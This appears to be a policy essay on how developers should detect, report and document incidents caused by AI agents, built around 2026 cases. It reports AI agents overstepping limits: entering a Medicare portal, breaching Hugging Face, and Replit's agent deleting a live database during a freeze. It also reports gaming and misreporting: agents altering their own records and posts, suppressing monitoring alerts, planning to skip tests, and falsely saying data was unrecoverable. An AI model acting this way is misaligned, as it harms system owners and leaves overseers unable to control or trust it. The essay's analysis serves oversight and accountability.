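In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. The model was supposed to use published statistics to answer research questions, such as how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

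Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from the tabled documents. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the national health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

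Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare incident at the time. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI began searching billions of old training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August its security team had documented it. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. It described the flaw and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

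Services Australia's cybersecurity team found the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, during its daily check of the inbox. On Monday, while work to secure the portal was under way, staff began testing whether the flaw was real. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity for the government. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

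Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said officials had not been confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing that day (Fortune, *Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says OpenAI took too long*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that writing to a public mailbox was also unacceptable (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

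### Detection, notice and response

The total delay has three parts. *Detection delay* lasts from the event until the organisation running the agent finds out about it. *Notice delay* lasts from then until the organisation tells the affected party. *Response delay* lasts from the notice until the affected party acts. Hoefer also sees at least three separate clocks in the case of the false homicide tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police.

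Here are the three delays for four of the 2026 incidents, with the time that a 72-hour deadline counted from detection would have saved:

| Incident | Detection delay | Notice delay | Response delay | Saved by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | About 54 days | About 29 days | 4 days to begin testing the flaw, 12 to contact OpenAI | About 26 days |
| False homicide tip | About two months or more | Probably days, at most about two weeks | Probably little to do, as the police email system had flagged the tip as spam | Little or nothing |
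| Hugging Face | About 9 days | Same day | None, as Hugging Face had already stopped the attack | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute's exercise | Up to 3 days | Up to a week | Not public in detail | At most 4 days |

For the Medicare portal, the deadline would have been 15 August. Services Australia would have heard 26 days sooner than it did, but still 57 days after the break-in. (Reports that give the total delay as 84 days, rather than 83, count from the American date, 18 June.) OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, but somebody there may have seen it earlier, so the 26 and 57 days are approximate.

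The Philadelphia incident is a clearer example of slow detection, since Anthropic took from July to late September to find the false tip. On 6 October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that Anthropic would have reported a breach like OpenAI's "within a matter of days or sooner". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, took this as a dig at OpenAI. Anthropic published its account of the false tip on 9 October. It had roughly kept to Orr's standard, since it told the police fairly soon after finding the tip. The police still objected because they measured the delay from July.

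A reporting deadline therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor agents and review their logs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity on the Medicare portal and paged staff for an urgent review (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). If that is right, this monitoring could have cut the detection delay from 54 days to hours, and would have given OpenAI a clear warning about three weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company is known to have tested the claim.

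If the law had required OpenAI to review the logs of such agents within a week and notify affected parties within another 72 hours, Services Australia would have heard by 29 June, 73 days earlier than it did. A week is probably too long for agents with live internet access and weakened safeguards. For those agents, a developer should have automatic alerts and a person who reads them the same day. For an agent in an environment with no outside connection, a monthly check of a sample of logs may be enough, provided the developer also tests whether the environment is really closed.

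Such a duty would be expensive. OpenAI has said that reviewing its agents' past activity costs more than $500,000 a day (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026). That review goes back to November 2025, so it is a poor guide to the cost of checking each run as it finishes, but the sum is large enough that developers will look for reasons to check less. Smaller deployers may not be able to check at all. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted in Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), advises organisations to assume that they can't see what their agents do in real time unless they have dedicated monitoring.

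Some developers also promise certain customers that they won't keep records. Orr could not tell the inquiry whether Anthropic's customers had used its models on Australian government systems, and cited the company's "zero data retention" policy. Customers have good reasons to want such a policy, such as protecting medical or legal files. Where the developer keeps no logs, the duty to keep and review them has to fall on the deployer.

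### When should the clock start?

Even with the same 72-hour period, the due date depends heavily on the starting point. For the Medicare portal, four possible rules give these dates:

| Clock starts at | Notice due | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The event | 22 June | The deadline can pass before anyone knows about the event |
| The day a diligent review would have found it | 29 June, if diligence means reviewing logs within a week | Somebody has to define diligence |
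| Awareness | 15 August | Developers have a reason not to look |
| A finding after investigation | About 13 September, if OpenAI finished investigating on the day it wrote | The developer decides how long to investigate |

Starting the notice period at the event would give developers the strongest reason to monitor, but it would penalise a careful company for an incident no reasonable check would have caught. Starting it at a formal finding is worse, because people can dispute what an agent did for months.

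They are still disputing it in this case. Reporters at The Record examined archived versions of the portal, and Bot Mutiny summarises their findings. An upgrade in March 2025 had enabled guest access, and the site's own code sent queries for statistics to a part of the server that required no login. On this reading, the agent may have been following the site's own code, and the files it wrote may have been chart images of a kind the portal generates routinely. Ciaran Martin, who once led the UK's cybersecurity agency, told the reporters it was not yet clear whether the event counted as a hack. The analysis came out before OpenAI said publicly that its model had run commands and retrieved credentials, so it does not address those claims. But a developer whose deadline depended on a finding of unauthorised access could have cited the same doubts as a reason not to report.

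The notice period should probably start when the developer reasonably believes that an agent has affected somebody else's systems or sent them something false, or when a diligent review would have led the developer to believe this. US health-privacy law already uses a similar reasonable-diligence test. The developer would not first have to decide whether the agent broke a law or why it acted.

As an exception, the notice period for incidents that happened before a duty to review logs took effect should start when the company actually finds them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search its past runs. If each old incident it found automatically counted as proof of a missed deadline, its competitors would be safest not searching theirs.

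Every notice should also include three dates: when the event happened, when the developer detected it, and when the developer sent the notice. Including them takes almost no work, and a regulator could use them to see whether a developer is slow to detect incidents or slow to report them.

### Is it better to wait for the facts?

OpenAI explained in its apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that it had waited because it wanted to give Australia a full account. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

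OpenAI investigated for four weeks before its email of 10 September, but waiting did not make the notice accurate. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, meaning passwords, keys and similar login details. Eighteen days later, it published a statement that the model had retrieved credentials from the same service. OpenAI may have used "credentials" in two senses. But if the later statement is right, Services Australia needed to know about the credentials so that it could replace them, and the email gave it no reason to do so.

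Early notices tend to contain mistakes, and some do harm. If OpenAI had announced in August that an agent had broken into Medicare, before checking what the agent had read, millions of Australians might have feared for their medical records. That is a good reason to delay a public statement, but a security team can cope with a message that may turn out to be wrong, as long as the sender labels it preliminary and promises to correct it.

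Early notices also take up responders' time. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to confirm that the flaw was real, and they could not do that for hundreds of vague messages a week. A developer can reduce this work by sending the relevant part of the agent's log with the first notice. OpenAI offered to provide its supporting evidence instead of including it, and the agency took 12 days to get in touch.

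A third worry, from ordinary cybersecurity, is that a notice can alert the attacker, who may then destroy evidence or steal more before losing access. This matters much less when the intruder is the developer's own agent, because the developer can switch it off. It remains a serious concern in cases of misuse, such as when a provider and the police are watching a criminal's account. It can also apply to an agent that is still running. During the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, an agent edited its earlier posts after somebody publicly challenged its code. The developer should therefore stop the agent and save its logs before telling anyone who might reply in public, but this should take hours at most.

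A developer should have few grounds for delaying a notice. The police or a national security agency might request a delay in writing, and that delay should have an end date. An unrepaired flaw is a reason to postpone the public account, but the owner of the affected server should then be told sooner. A developer should not be able to delay because it doesn't yet know the cause, hasn't finished investigating or is unsure which law applies. Nor should it approve its own delay. Under the US securities rule, the Attorney General makes that decision, and an AI law could assign it to the office that receives the reports.

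### Reporting in stages

Under staged reporting, which several European laws already require, the first notice can contain very little information. In the Medicare portal case, about three sentences would have been enough in August. OpenAI could have written that one of its models had run commands on the statistics server on 19 June, that the test was over, and that Services Australia should check the server and change its passwords while OpenAI investigated.

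In the next stage, the developer sends an update whenever it learns something that changes what the recipient should do, such as the discovery about credentials. Fixed weekly updates would be easier to enforce, but they would take engineers away from the investigation even when there was nothing new to report. A duty to correct errors promptly matters more than a fixed schedule. The full analysis comes last, and it is the only stage where the industry's objection to short deadlines really applies.

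Some events don't need an urgent first notice. On the same day in June, the agent tried and failed to get past the access controls of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the statistics that OpenAI's agents downloaded from the institute appear to have been public. OpenAI judged that this fell below its unpublished threshold for disclosure, but told the institute anyway on 24 September, two weeks after writing to Services Australia (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

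An event can be urgent for the company running the agent even if it is minor for the recipient of a report. OpenAI's view is defensible for the institute, since websites get failed intrusion attempts all the time and a monthly list from each developer would be enough for their operators. But the failed attempts warranted an immediate alert inside OpenAI, because the agent went straight on to the Medicare portal.

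### A schedule by recipient and severity

This schedule counts every period from reasonable belief, or from the day a diligent review would have produced it:

| Severity | Affected party | Government office | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent: the activity continues, or somebody's safety is at risk | At once, within hours | Within 24 hours | As soon as people need to protect themselves |
| Serious: an agent has entered or changed an outside system, or sent a false report to an authority, and has stopped | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours, with a full report within 60 days | A short statement within 30 days, unless a flaw is still open |
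| Minor: an attempt failed, or an agent crossed a limit without affecting outsiders | Within 30 days, if they can use the information | Quarterly summary, with the number of runs searched | Quarterly totals |

Affected parties should get notice first because they need the least information and lose the most by waiting. A one-day deadline is short but realistic. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it connected the attack with its own test, and a first notice can simply repeat what the agent's transcript shows. A company that finds dozens of old incidents at once may need longer for some, and should start with those where a flaw or a password is still exposed.

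A government office usually can't repair the victim's server, so it can be told a little later than the victim. Telling it is useful because it can notice when several developers report the same problem. A 72-hour deadline also matches the New York and Illinois laws, so developers don't have to run another process. Sixty days for the full report is generous, because OpenAI published a 37-page account of the most complicated known breach five weeks after first announcing its role.

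The severity levels are based on effects rather than causes, because a developer can often see the effects in its logs within hours, while causes can take months to establish. The false homicide tip counts as serious even though it did no known harm, because detectives might have spent days on it. The exact numbers are judgement calls, and a regulator should revise them once it has seen how companies cope.

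Under this schedule, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI by 13 August, or by 27 June if the law had also required a log review within a week. With the 24-hour deadline alone, the Philadelphia police would have heard at most a couple of weeks earlier than they did. They would have heard in July only if Anthropic had monitored the test.

None of these deadlines applies to the recipient. Services Australia has a 24-hour security centre, but its staff checked the tip-off inbox only once a day. They also confirmed the flaw before telling the Australian Signals Directorate. This repeated OpenAI's mistake on a smaller scale, because both organisations wanted to be sure before passing the news on. A developer's duty to notify should continue until a person at the receiving organisation has acknowledged the notice. Agencies should pass on a credible warning the same day, marked as unconfirmed.

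Australia is considering changes to both companies' reporting obligations and the government's own procedures for escalating an incident. The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, covers both. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Despite the article's headline, the government has so far committed only to considering a reporting duty. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI is also setting up a taskforce of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. The government plans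 to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

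## Who should be told, and what does each need to know?

OpenAI could have warned Services Australia in about three sentences, but another developer would have learned almost nothing from that warning. A developer can inform both by keeping one complete internal record of the incident and sending each recipient the parts it can use. The company's lawyers may want to keep some of the record confidential.

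### What each recipient can do with a report

An affected party can change passwords, restore altered files, search its logs and warn its users. To do this, it needs to know when the agent acted (including the time zone), which accounts and network addresses the agent used, and what the agent read, changed, copied or left behind. It also needs to know whether the agent has stopped and whom to call. It usually doesn't need the model's name or an explanation of the agent's behaviour. If the agent deceived somebody, as in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, that person needs to know what was false.

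Any of the victim's data that the agent read is probably in the developer's transcripts, which investigators need and the victim may want deleted. The developer should tell the victim what data it holds, restrict who can open it, and agree on a deletion date.

The maker of the exploited software can fix the flaw for all its users. It needs the product version, the steps the agent took and any code the agent wrote, so its engineers can reproduce the attack. The same details would help an attacker, so the developer should send them privately. The maker would also benefit from knowing how quickly the agent found the flaw, because anyone with a similar model may be able to find it too. It doesn't need to know whose server the agent entered.

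National cyber agencies can warn people the developer has never heard of. CISA uses incident reports to help victims, spot trends across sectors and warn other potential victims, according to a fact sheet quoted by The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service. To do this, an agency needs technical traces of the intrusion and needs to know what the flaw was, which sector was affected and whether the activity continues. When the intruder is an AI agent, the agency should also learn early who can switch the agent off and whether it came from a company's test, so that police don't spend days looking for a criminal. The agency has little use for details of how the developer trained the model.

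AI regulators and safety institutes can test the model themselves and compare incidents at several companies. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between reconstructing a single event and looking for patterns across many. A regulator looking for patterns needs the same basic fields from every developer, but to reconstruct an event it may also need full logs, the exact model version and the settings that control randomness in the model's output. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers give investigators secure access to the model for serious incidents, for example on the developer's premises. Regulators will rarely need the personal data in the files an agent opened.

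They may also need outside help. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood, rather than on established incident-response firms. A serious case probably calls for both, because incident-response firms know how to examine a compromised server and METR has experience reading agents' reasoning.

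Other developers can check their own systems for the same weakness. They need to know what made the behaviour likely and what it looked like in the logs, but not the victim's name. METR's finding about impossible tasks is a good example of what to share. According to Johnson, many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026. If that is roughly right, one company's description of what to search for could help others find many incidents. But GovAI points out that the EU's reporting rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

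Customers who run agents on the model involved in an incident can remove a permission, turn off a tool or check their own records. They need to know which products and versions have the problem and whether the usual safeguards would have prevented it. The question about safeguards mattered after the Hugging Face breach because customers were already using one of the two models involved.

Most people can't do much about a particular incident, but they can judge whether a company is careful, and outside experts can find mistakes in its account. Arnold and Llerena write that outsiders' analysis of the Hugging Face breach was invaluable, and that many of the best questions came from academics, sceptics, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors. The public needs a plain account of the event, the harm, the delays and the planned changes, but not personal data or details that would let someone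 repeat the attack.

| Recipient | What the agent touched | Log extracts | The exploited flaw | Model, instructions and safeguards | Cause and planned fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected party | First notice, in full | First notice, for its own systems | First notice, if its systems have the flaw | If it asks | Later update |
| Software maker | Not needed | Only the steps of the attack | First notice, in full | Rarely needed | Not needed |
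| National cyber agency | Summary | Technical traces | First notice | Whether the agent is under control | Summary |
| AI regulator or safety institute | Summary without personal data | In full, on request | Summary | First notice, as far as known | Final report |
| Other developers | No names | Redacted examples | If they use the same software | After analysis | After analysis |
| Customers | If it involved their data | What to search for in their own logs | If they have to update something | Products and versions with the problem | Summary |
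| Public | Summary | Selected and redacted | After a repair | Summary | Summary |

### What an agent report adds to a breach report

CISA asks for ten things in an ordinary cyber incident report, according to PubKGroup, a publisher that covers US government contracting: the time, place, type of activity, a detailed narrative, the number of people or systems affected, the organisation's name, a contact, the severity, the infrastructure sector, and who else knows. A company could provide all ten without mentioning which model was involved or what its instructions were. A report on an incident caused by an AI agent needs eight more items.

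Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to give the exact model and version, so that investigators can group incidents involving the same system. They also want developers to keep a log of changes, because a small update can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developer doesn't understand. In April 2025, an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering. The company concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem.

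The report should next describe the agent's permissions and tools. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording both the tools an agent could have used and those it did use. A large difference suggests that the agent had more access than its task required. The report should also specify whose identity the agent was using. An agent that deletes files with its user's password leaves much the same traces as the user would, and the owner of the files needs to know which of them deleted them.

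An agent takes instructions from the user's request and from a system prompt, which is standing text from the developer or deployer. It may also act on text it reads during a task. Ezell and colleagues cite a case from May 2025 in which a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. An investigator who couldn't see the system prompt might have blamed the model's training.

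The report should also list any safeguards that staff had switched off, and include or summarise the log of the agent's actions. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an agent's intended level of autonomy may differ from its actual level. For example, a company may require a person to approve each step, but that person may click "approve" without reading.

The remaining items are how the incident was detected, whether similar events came before it, and whether the agent has stopped. The method of detection is particularly useful to other developers. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies now rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. If an AI monitor missed an incident and a person found it by chance, every company with a similar monitor should know.

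The EU's reporting fields for general-purpose models come closer to this list than CISA's do. act legal counts nine, and the last two cover the inputs and outputs that led to the incident, any safeguards that failed or that the model got around, and related patterns such as near misses. But none of the nine specifically covers how the provider detected the incident or whom else it has told. The second omission is easy to fix, since CISA already asks ordinary companies whom else they have told.

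In 2025, the OECD published a common framework of 29 criteria for reporting AI incidents, mainly to let governments compare incidents across countries and sectors. The framework is a reasonable basis for the shared fields in a government database, but investigators of an agent incident would also need the agent's logs.

### Keeping evidence that investigators can use

Much of this information is lost if nobody saves it in time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. OpenAI took about 54 days to find the Medicare breach. Under a 30-day limit, the transcripts would have been deleted more than three weeks before OpenAI found it.

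The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Act's main high-risk requirements start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. They also note that the Act doesn't specify log fields for an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or tasks it passes to other agents. Six months may also be too short if an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory gradually. The EU Code's five-year retention period is of limited help, because a company may delete the evidence before it notices the incident.

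Keeping everything for years would be expensive and would create a large store of private conversations. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies extend when an investigation begins, with longer periods for agents that handle purchases, financial decisions or other risky tasks. Companies might also keep a compact list of each agent's outside actions for a year or more, and the full text for less time. The list would show that an agent had filed a visa form, though perhaps not why. GovAI's proposed preservation rules would at least stop each company from choosing the period that suits it.

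Stored logs also have to be usable. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) describes advice to US agencies that starts from whether they can use their logs when an attack happens. An agent's log can be complete and still be hard to use. It may record where on the screen the agent clicked, when the investigator needs to know that the agent approved a payment. If the agent worked across several computers whose clocks disagreed, the investigator may not be able to tell which action came first.

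Agents can also alter their own records, as METR found in the Hugging Face case. Software outside the agent's control should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't reach it. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, a common technique in computer security, so that if someone later changes an entry, the codes no longer match. This reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it, and it can't help if the software never recorded what the agent did. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers who know the reporting rules may design attacks to avoid being reported.

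Complete logs can expose private information such as medical questions, passwords and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues would put a redacted log in the report and keep the full version for investigators who ask for it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that somebody could attack a company purely to force it to file a report that exposes confidential information. They suggest that standardised reports use broad categories and avoid narrative text, because a rare combination of details can identify the organisation involved. That is sensible for public statistics but a poor rule for reports to engineers, who need the sequence of events to learn from the incident.

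Investigators should treat an agent's own explanations with particular caution and check them against the log of what it did. The reasoning an agent writes before acting can be strong evidence. In one evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite, an OpenAI agent wrote a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions, and penalising a model for writing about cheating can train it to hide the intention. An explanation requested afterwards is weaker evidence still, because the model may produce a plausible story from the text in its context.

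### A worked example: Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product writes software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin described in a series of public posts how the agent deleted his live database despite his order to freeze changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that it had panicked and that he couldn't recover the data, but Replit's rollback feature, which restores an earlier version, worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones.

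Wei and Heim list what appears to be the same incident among AI harms, but describe it as an accidental deletion of all of a company's code. Losing a database and losing code require different repairs, so a short factual notice from Replit would have helped others as well as Lemkin. The table outlines such a notice and what a final report would have to establish.

| Item | First notice, within a day | Final report |
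|---|---|---|
| Event | Our coding agent deleted a customer's live database | Every command in order, with times |
| Harm | About 1,200 executives' records and a similar number of company records are missing | What the rollback restored, what it did not, and the hours of work lost |
| Model and version | The product's name, and the model if known | Exact model, agent software and system prompt, with recent changes |
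| Permissions and tools | The agent could change live data | Why it had this access, and whose credentials it used |
| Instructions | The customer reports that he had ordered a freeze | The wording of the order, and whether the agent still had it in its context |
| Safeguards | No technical lock enforced the freeze | Which checks were missing or failed |
| Detection | The customer told us | Whether Replit's monitoring raised an alert |
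| Earlier events | The customer had complained of invented data; we are checking other accounts | Number of similar deletions, and number of sessions searched |
| Status | Whether the agent can still change the database | Date of each repair, and results of testing it |
| What to do now | Try the rollback, and do not rely on the agent's advice about recovery | Settings that other customers should change |

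The last line of the first notice would have mattered most to Lemkin, because the agent had told him the opposite. Replit could have written it without knowing why the agent deleted anything.

"The agent panicked" is not a usable cause for the final report. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in how the developer built the system, the circumstances the agent met, and errors of observation, understanding, decision or action. Here the system allowed an agent to change live data during a freeze. The circumstances may have included empty results from database queries, which the agent mentioned in its account. The agent may have erred by misreading those results and ignoring an order. Replit could fix the first cause and test the repair even if nobody established the others.

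Lemkin was both the customer and the affected party, so he was the obvious person to notify first. Replit's other customers needed the advice about settings, and so did rival makers of coding agents. Replit built its agent on other companies' models, so the model's developer also had reason to ask whether its other customers had seen the same behaviour. A national cyber agency would have had little to do.

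### How a victim can find out whose agent it was

Lemkin knew whose agent had deleted his database, but a third party usually doesn't know whose agent has entered its server. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain that the evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them. The company has logs linked to an account, but may not know what the agent did outside its systems or which of its many sessions to examine.

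Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two. An authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, puts a distinctive code where the agent will read it, for example as a reference number in a support message. When the agent passes that text to its model, the code enters the logs of the company hosting the model. The authorised body then sends the code and a narrow time window to the companies that might be the host, and they search their logs for it. A host that finds a match can warn the customer, suspend the account and preserve the evidence.

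A random code of six letters and digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, so a chance match within a few minutes of logs is very unlikely. In the experiments, such codes identified the right session almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. A malicious operator could filter out the codes, so for those cases Chocron and colleagues put the signal in the meaning of the text, such as a particular combination of a web page's subject, layout and style. An operator who removes this signal also removes information the agent needs for its task.

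The method works only if someone notices the agent while it is still active or happens to have given it a distinctive code. Many websites already issue such codes as application or ticket numbers, so searching for one might trace an old form to a test transcript. But an official would first have to suspect that an AI agent had filled in the form. The host must also have kept its logs, which rules out customers with zero-retention agreements, and the method doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers.

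The search also affects other customers' privacy, because it covers their conversations. Chocron and colleagues would have hosts accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and record each one for audit. A law adopting the method should probably also require independent review of those records, since a government could use the same search to find the author of a document it disliked.

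GovAI also wants governments to require more reliable attribution. Until they do, the simplest improvement is for developers to answer victims' questions through the kind of reporting channel that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend.

### Contact points and duplicate reports

Notices also have to reach the right person at the victim's organisation. Many websites publish a security contact in a standard file called security.txt, but an address is not enough if staff check it once a day, as happened with the Medicare email. A reporting office could keep a directory of staffed contacts at developers, public bodies and large service providers. For a small business or a volunteer project, the best route may be through the company that hosts its website or code. The UK AI Security Institute used GitHub in this way.

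An unexpected email about an AI break-in may be mistaken for phishing. According to PubKGroup, CISA uses an official account when it contacts organisations about their reports, and developers should do the same. They could also publish a phone number that recipients can call to check that a notice is real, and include a detail the recipient can confirm in its own system, such as the name of a file the agent created.

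Different parties may report the same event to different offices. Hugging Face went to the FBI about the July breach, while OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. A single portal reduces paperwork, but one form may not suit every reporter. Wei and Heim found several arrangements in other industries. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, while the drug regulator has one main system, MedWatch, with different forms for different reporters. Another option is a common standard that governments, companies and non-profits all use in their own systems.

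The MedWatch model seems the better starting point for AI agents. A developer could complete a detailed form and a victim a short one, with the same core fields in both. Offices could then give related reports a shared incident number. Until it is known whose agent was responsible, offices can match reports only by their times and technical traces, so even the short form should have fields for both.

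### Sharing between agencies and countries

A report is of little use in an office that can't act on it. Arnold and Llerena argue that states often lack the resources and expertise to handle national security risks, so the federal government is the natural recipient of the most serious information. But some state laws limit what agencies can share from companies' assessments of the risks of using their own models internally. The incident-reporting provisions are less restrictive and let officials share reports within government. A warning sign that appears only in an assessment, such as a model deceiving staff without causing a reportable incident, could therefore remain in one state office.

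Arnold and Llerena want states to share such information with federal officials, governors and legislatures, provided that every recipient keeps it confidential. They would also let government warn vulnerable companies, such as when an agent has found a flaw in widely used software. These warnings would be important because a developer can notify the owner of the server its agent entered but usually doesn't know who else runs the same software.

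Companies have good reason to worry that wider sharing will cause leaks. Officials can reduce the risk by sharing less. A federal cyber agency may need the technical traces but not the company's name, and CISA already shares information from incident reports in anonymised form. NIST's November bulletin lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work.

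Agents also cross borders easily. One of OpenAI's agents, for instance, entered an Australian government server. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU if they have suitable confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena urge the US to use this provision, because the EU's AI Office may receive reports that would help protect Americans. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI sent the AI Office a notification that California did not require.

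Direct notice is still needed when governments exchange incident reports across borders. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach only to Brussels or Washington, officials there would have had to work out which Australian agency to call, even though OpenAI already knew whose server its agent had entered. Their confidentiality rules might also have slowed them down.

### Does the federal guidance neglect victims?

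Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the federal guidance does too little to protect victims. The guidance includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties. But a hospital that finds an unidentified intruder in its systems can't rely on this practice unless the agent's developer has adopted it, and the hospital may not know which developer to ask.

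The agencies could publish a short companion guide for victims. It should tell them to preserve their logs, record exact times and save any text the agent wrote, including messages it might edit later. It should also list contacts at major developers and model hosts, and name one government office that will forward an enquiry when the victim doesn't know whose agent it was. Preserving the logs is most urgent, because a developer's notice may arrive months later and the victim will need its own records to check it.

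## Does reporting invite lawsuits, and should those who report be protected?

A candid incident report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents, using several of OpenAI's own disclosures. He also accused the company of disclosing too little, so the case gives developers' lawyers reasons both to limit disclosure and to expand it.

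### What California took from OpenAI's own disclosures

Bonta relies on two state laws. One forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and he alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tested its models. The other lets public officials act against a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

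He is also seeking civil penalties. The unfair-competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading document as a separate violation. California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson this way in a case about surgical mesh.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also uses OpenAI's statement that it learned of the July attack days late, from Hugging Face, as evidence of poor monitoring. Boone reports that Bonta cites two more OpenAI publications, an October disclosure that agents the company used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and November research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

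OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri defended the company by pointing to the technical and independent reports it had published. He said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

Bonta is just as critical of OpenAI for withholding information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his allegation that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the allegation is true, fuller answers would have given Bonta more evidence about the incidents but no grounds to claim that OpenAI obstructed him.

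Companies can also face claims over their warnings. In a private lawsuit from the same month, four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law, seeking court orders against them. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the false homicide tip that Anthropic had disclosed and a statement in Anthropic's prospectus that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic had little choice about the prospectus statement, since it was a required risk factor. The organisations also sued Google, which had disclosed far less about its own agents' break-ins.

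A company's own statements are usually admissible against it in US courts. Courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that the company was negligent, since companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. But many courts don't extend this rule to the investigation that led to the repair. A postmortem's list of planned fixes may therefore have more protection than its account of what went wrong.

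Disclosing earlier warnings carries the most legal risk, because negligence depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI's August report described alerts in May, June and early July. Other developers can learn a lot from that history, but Bonta can also use it to support his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

### Is it a crime if nobody directed the agent?

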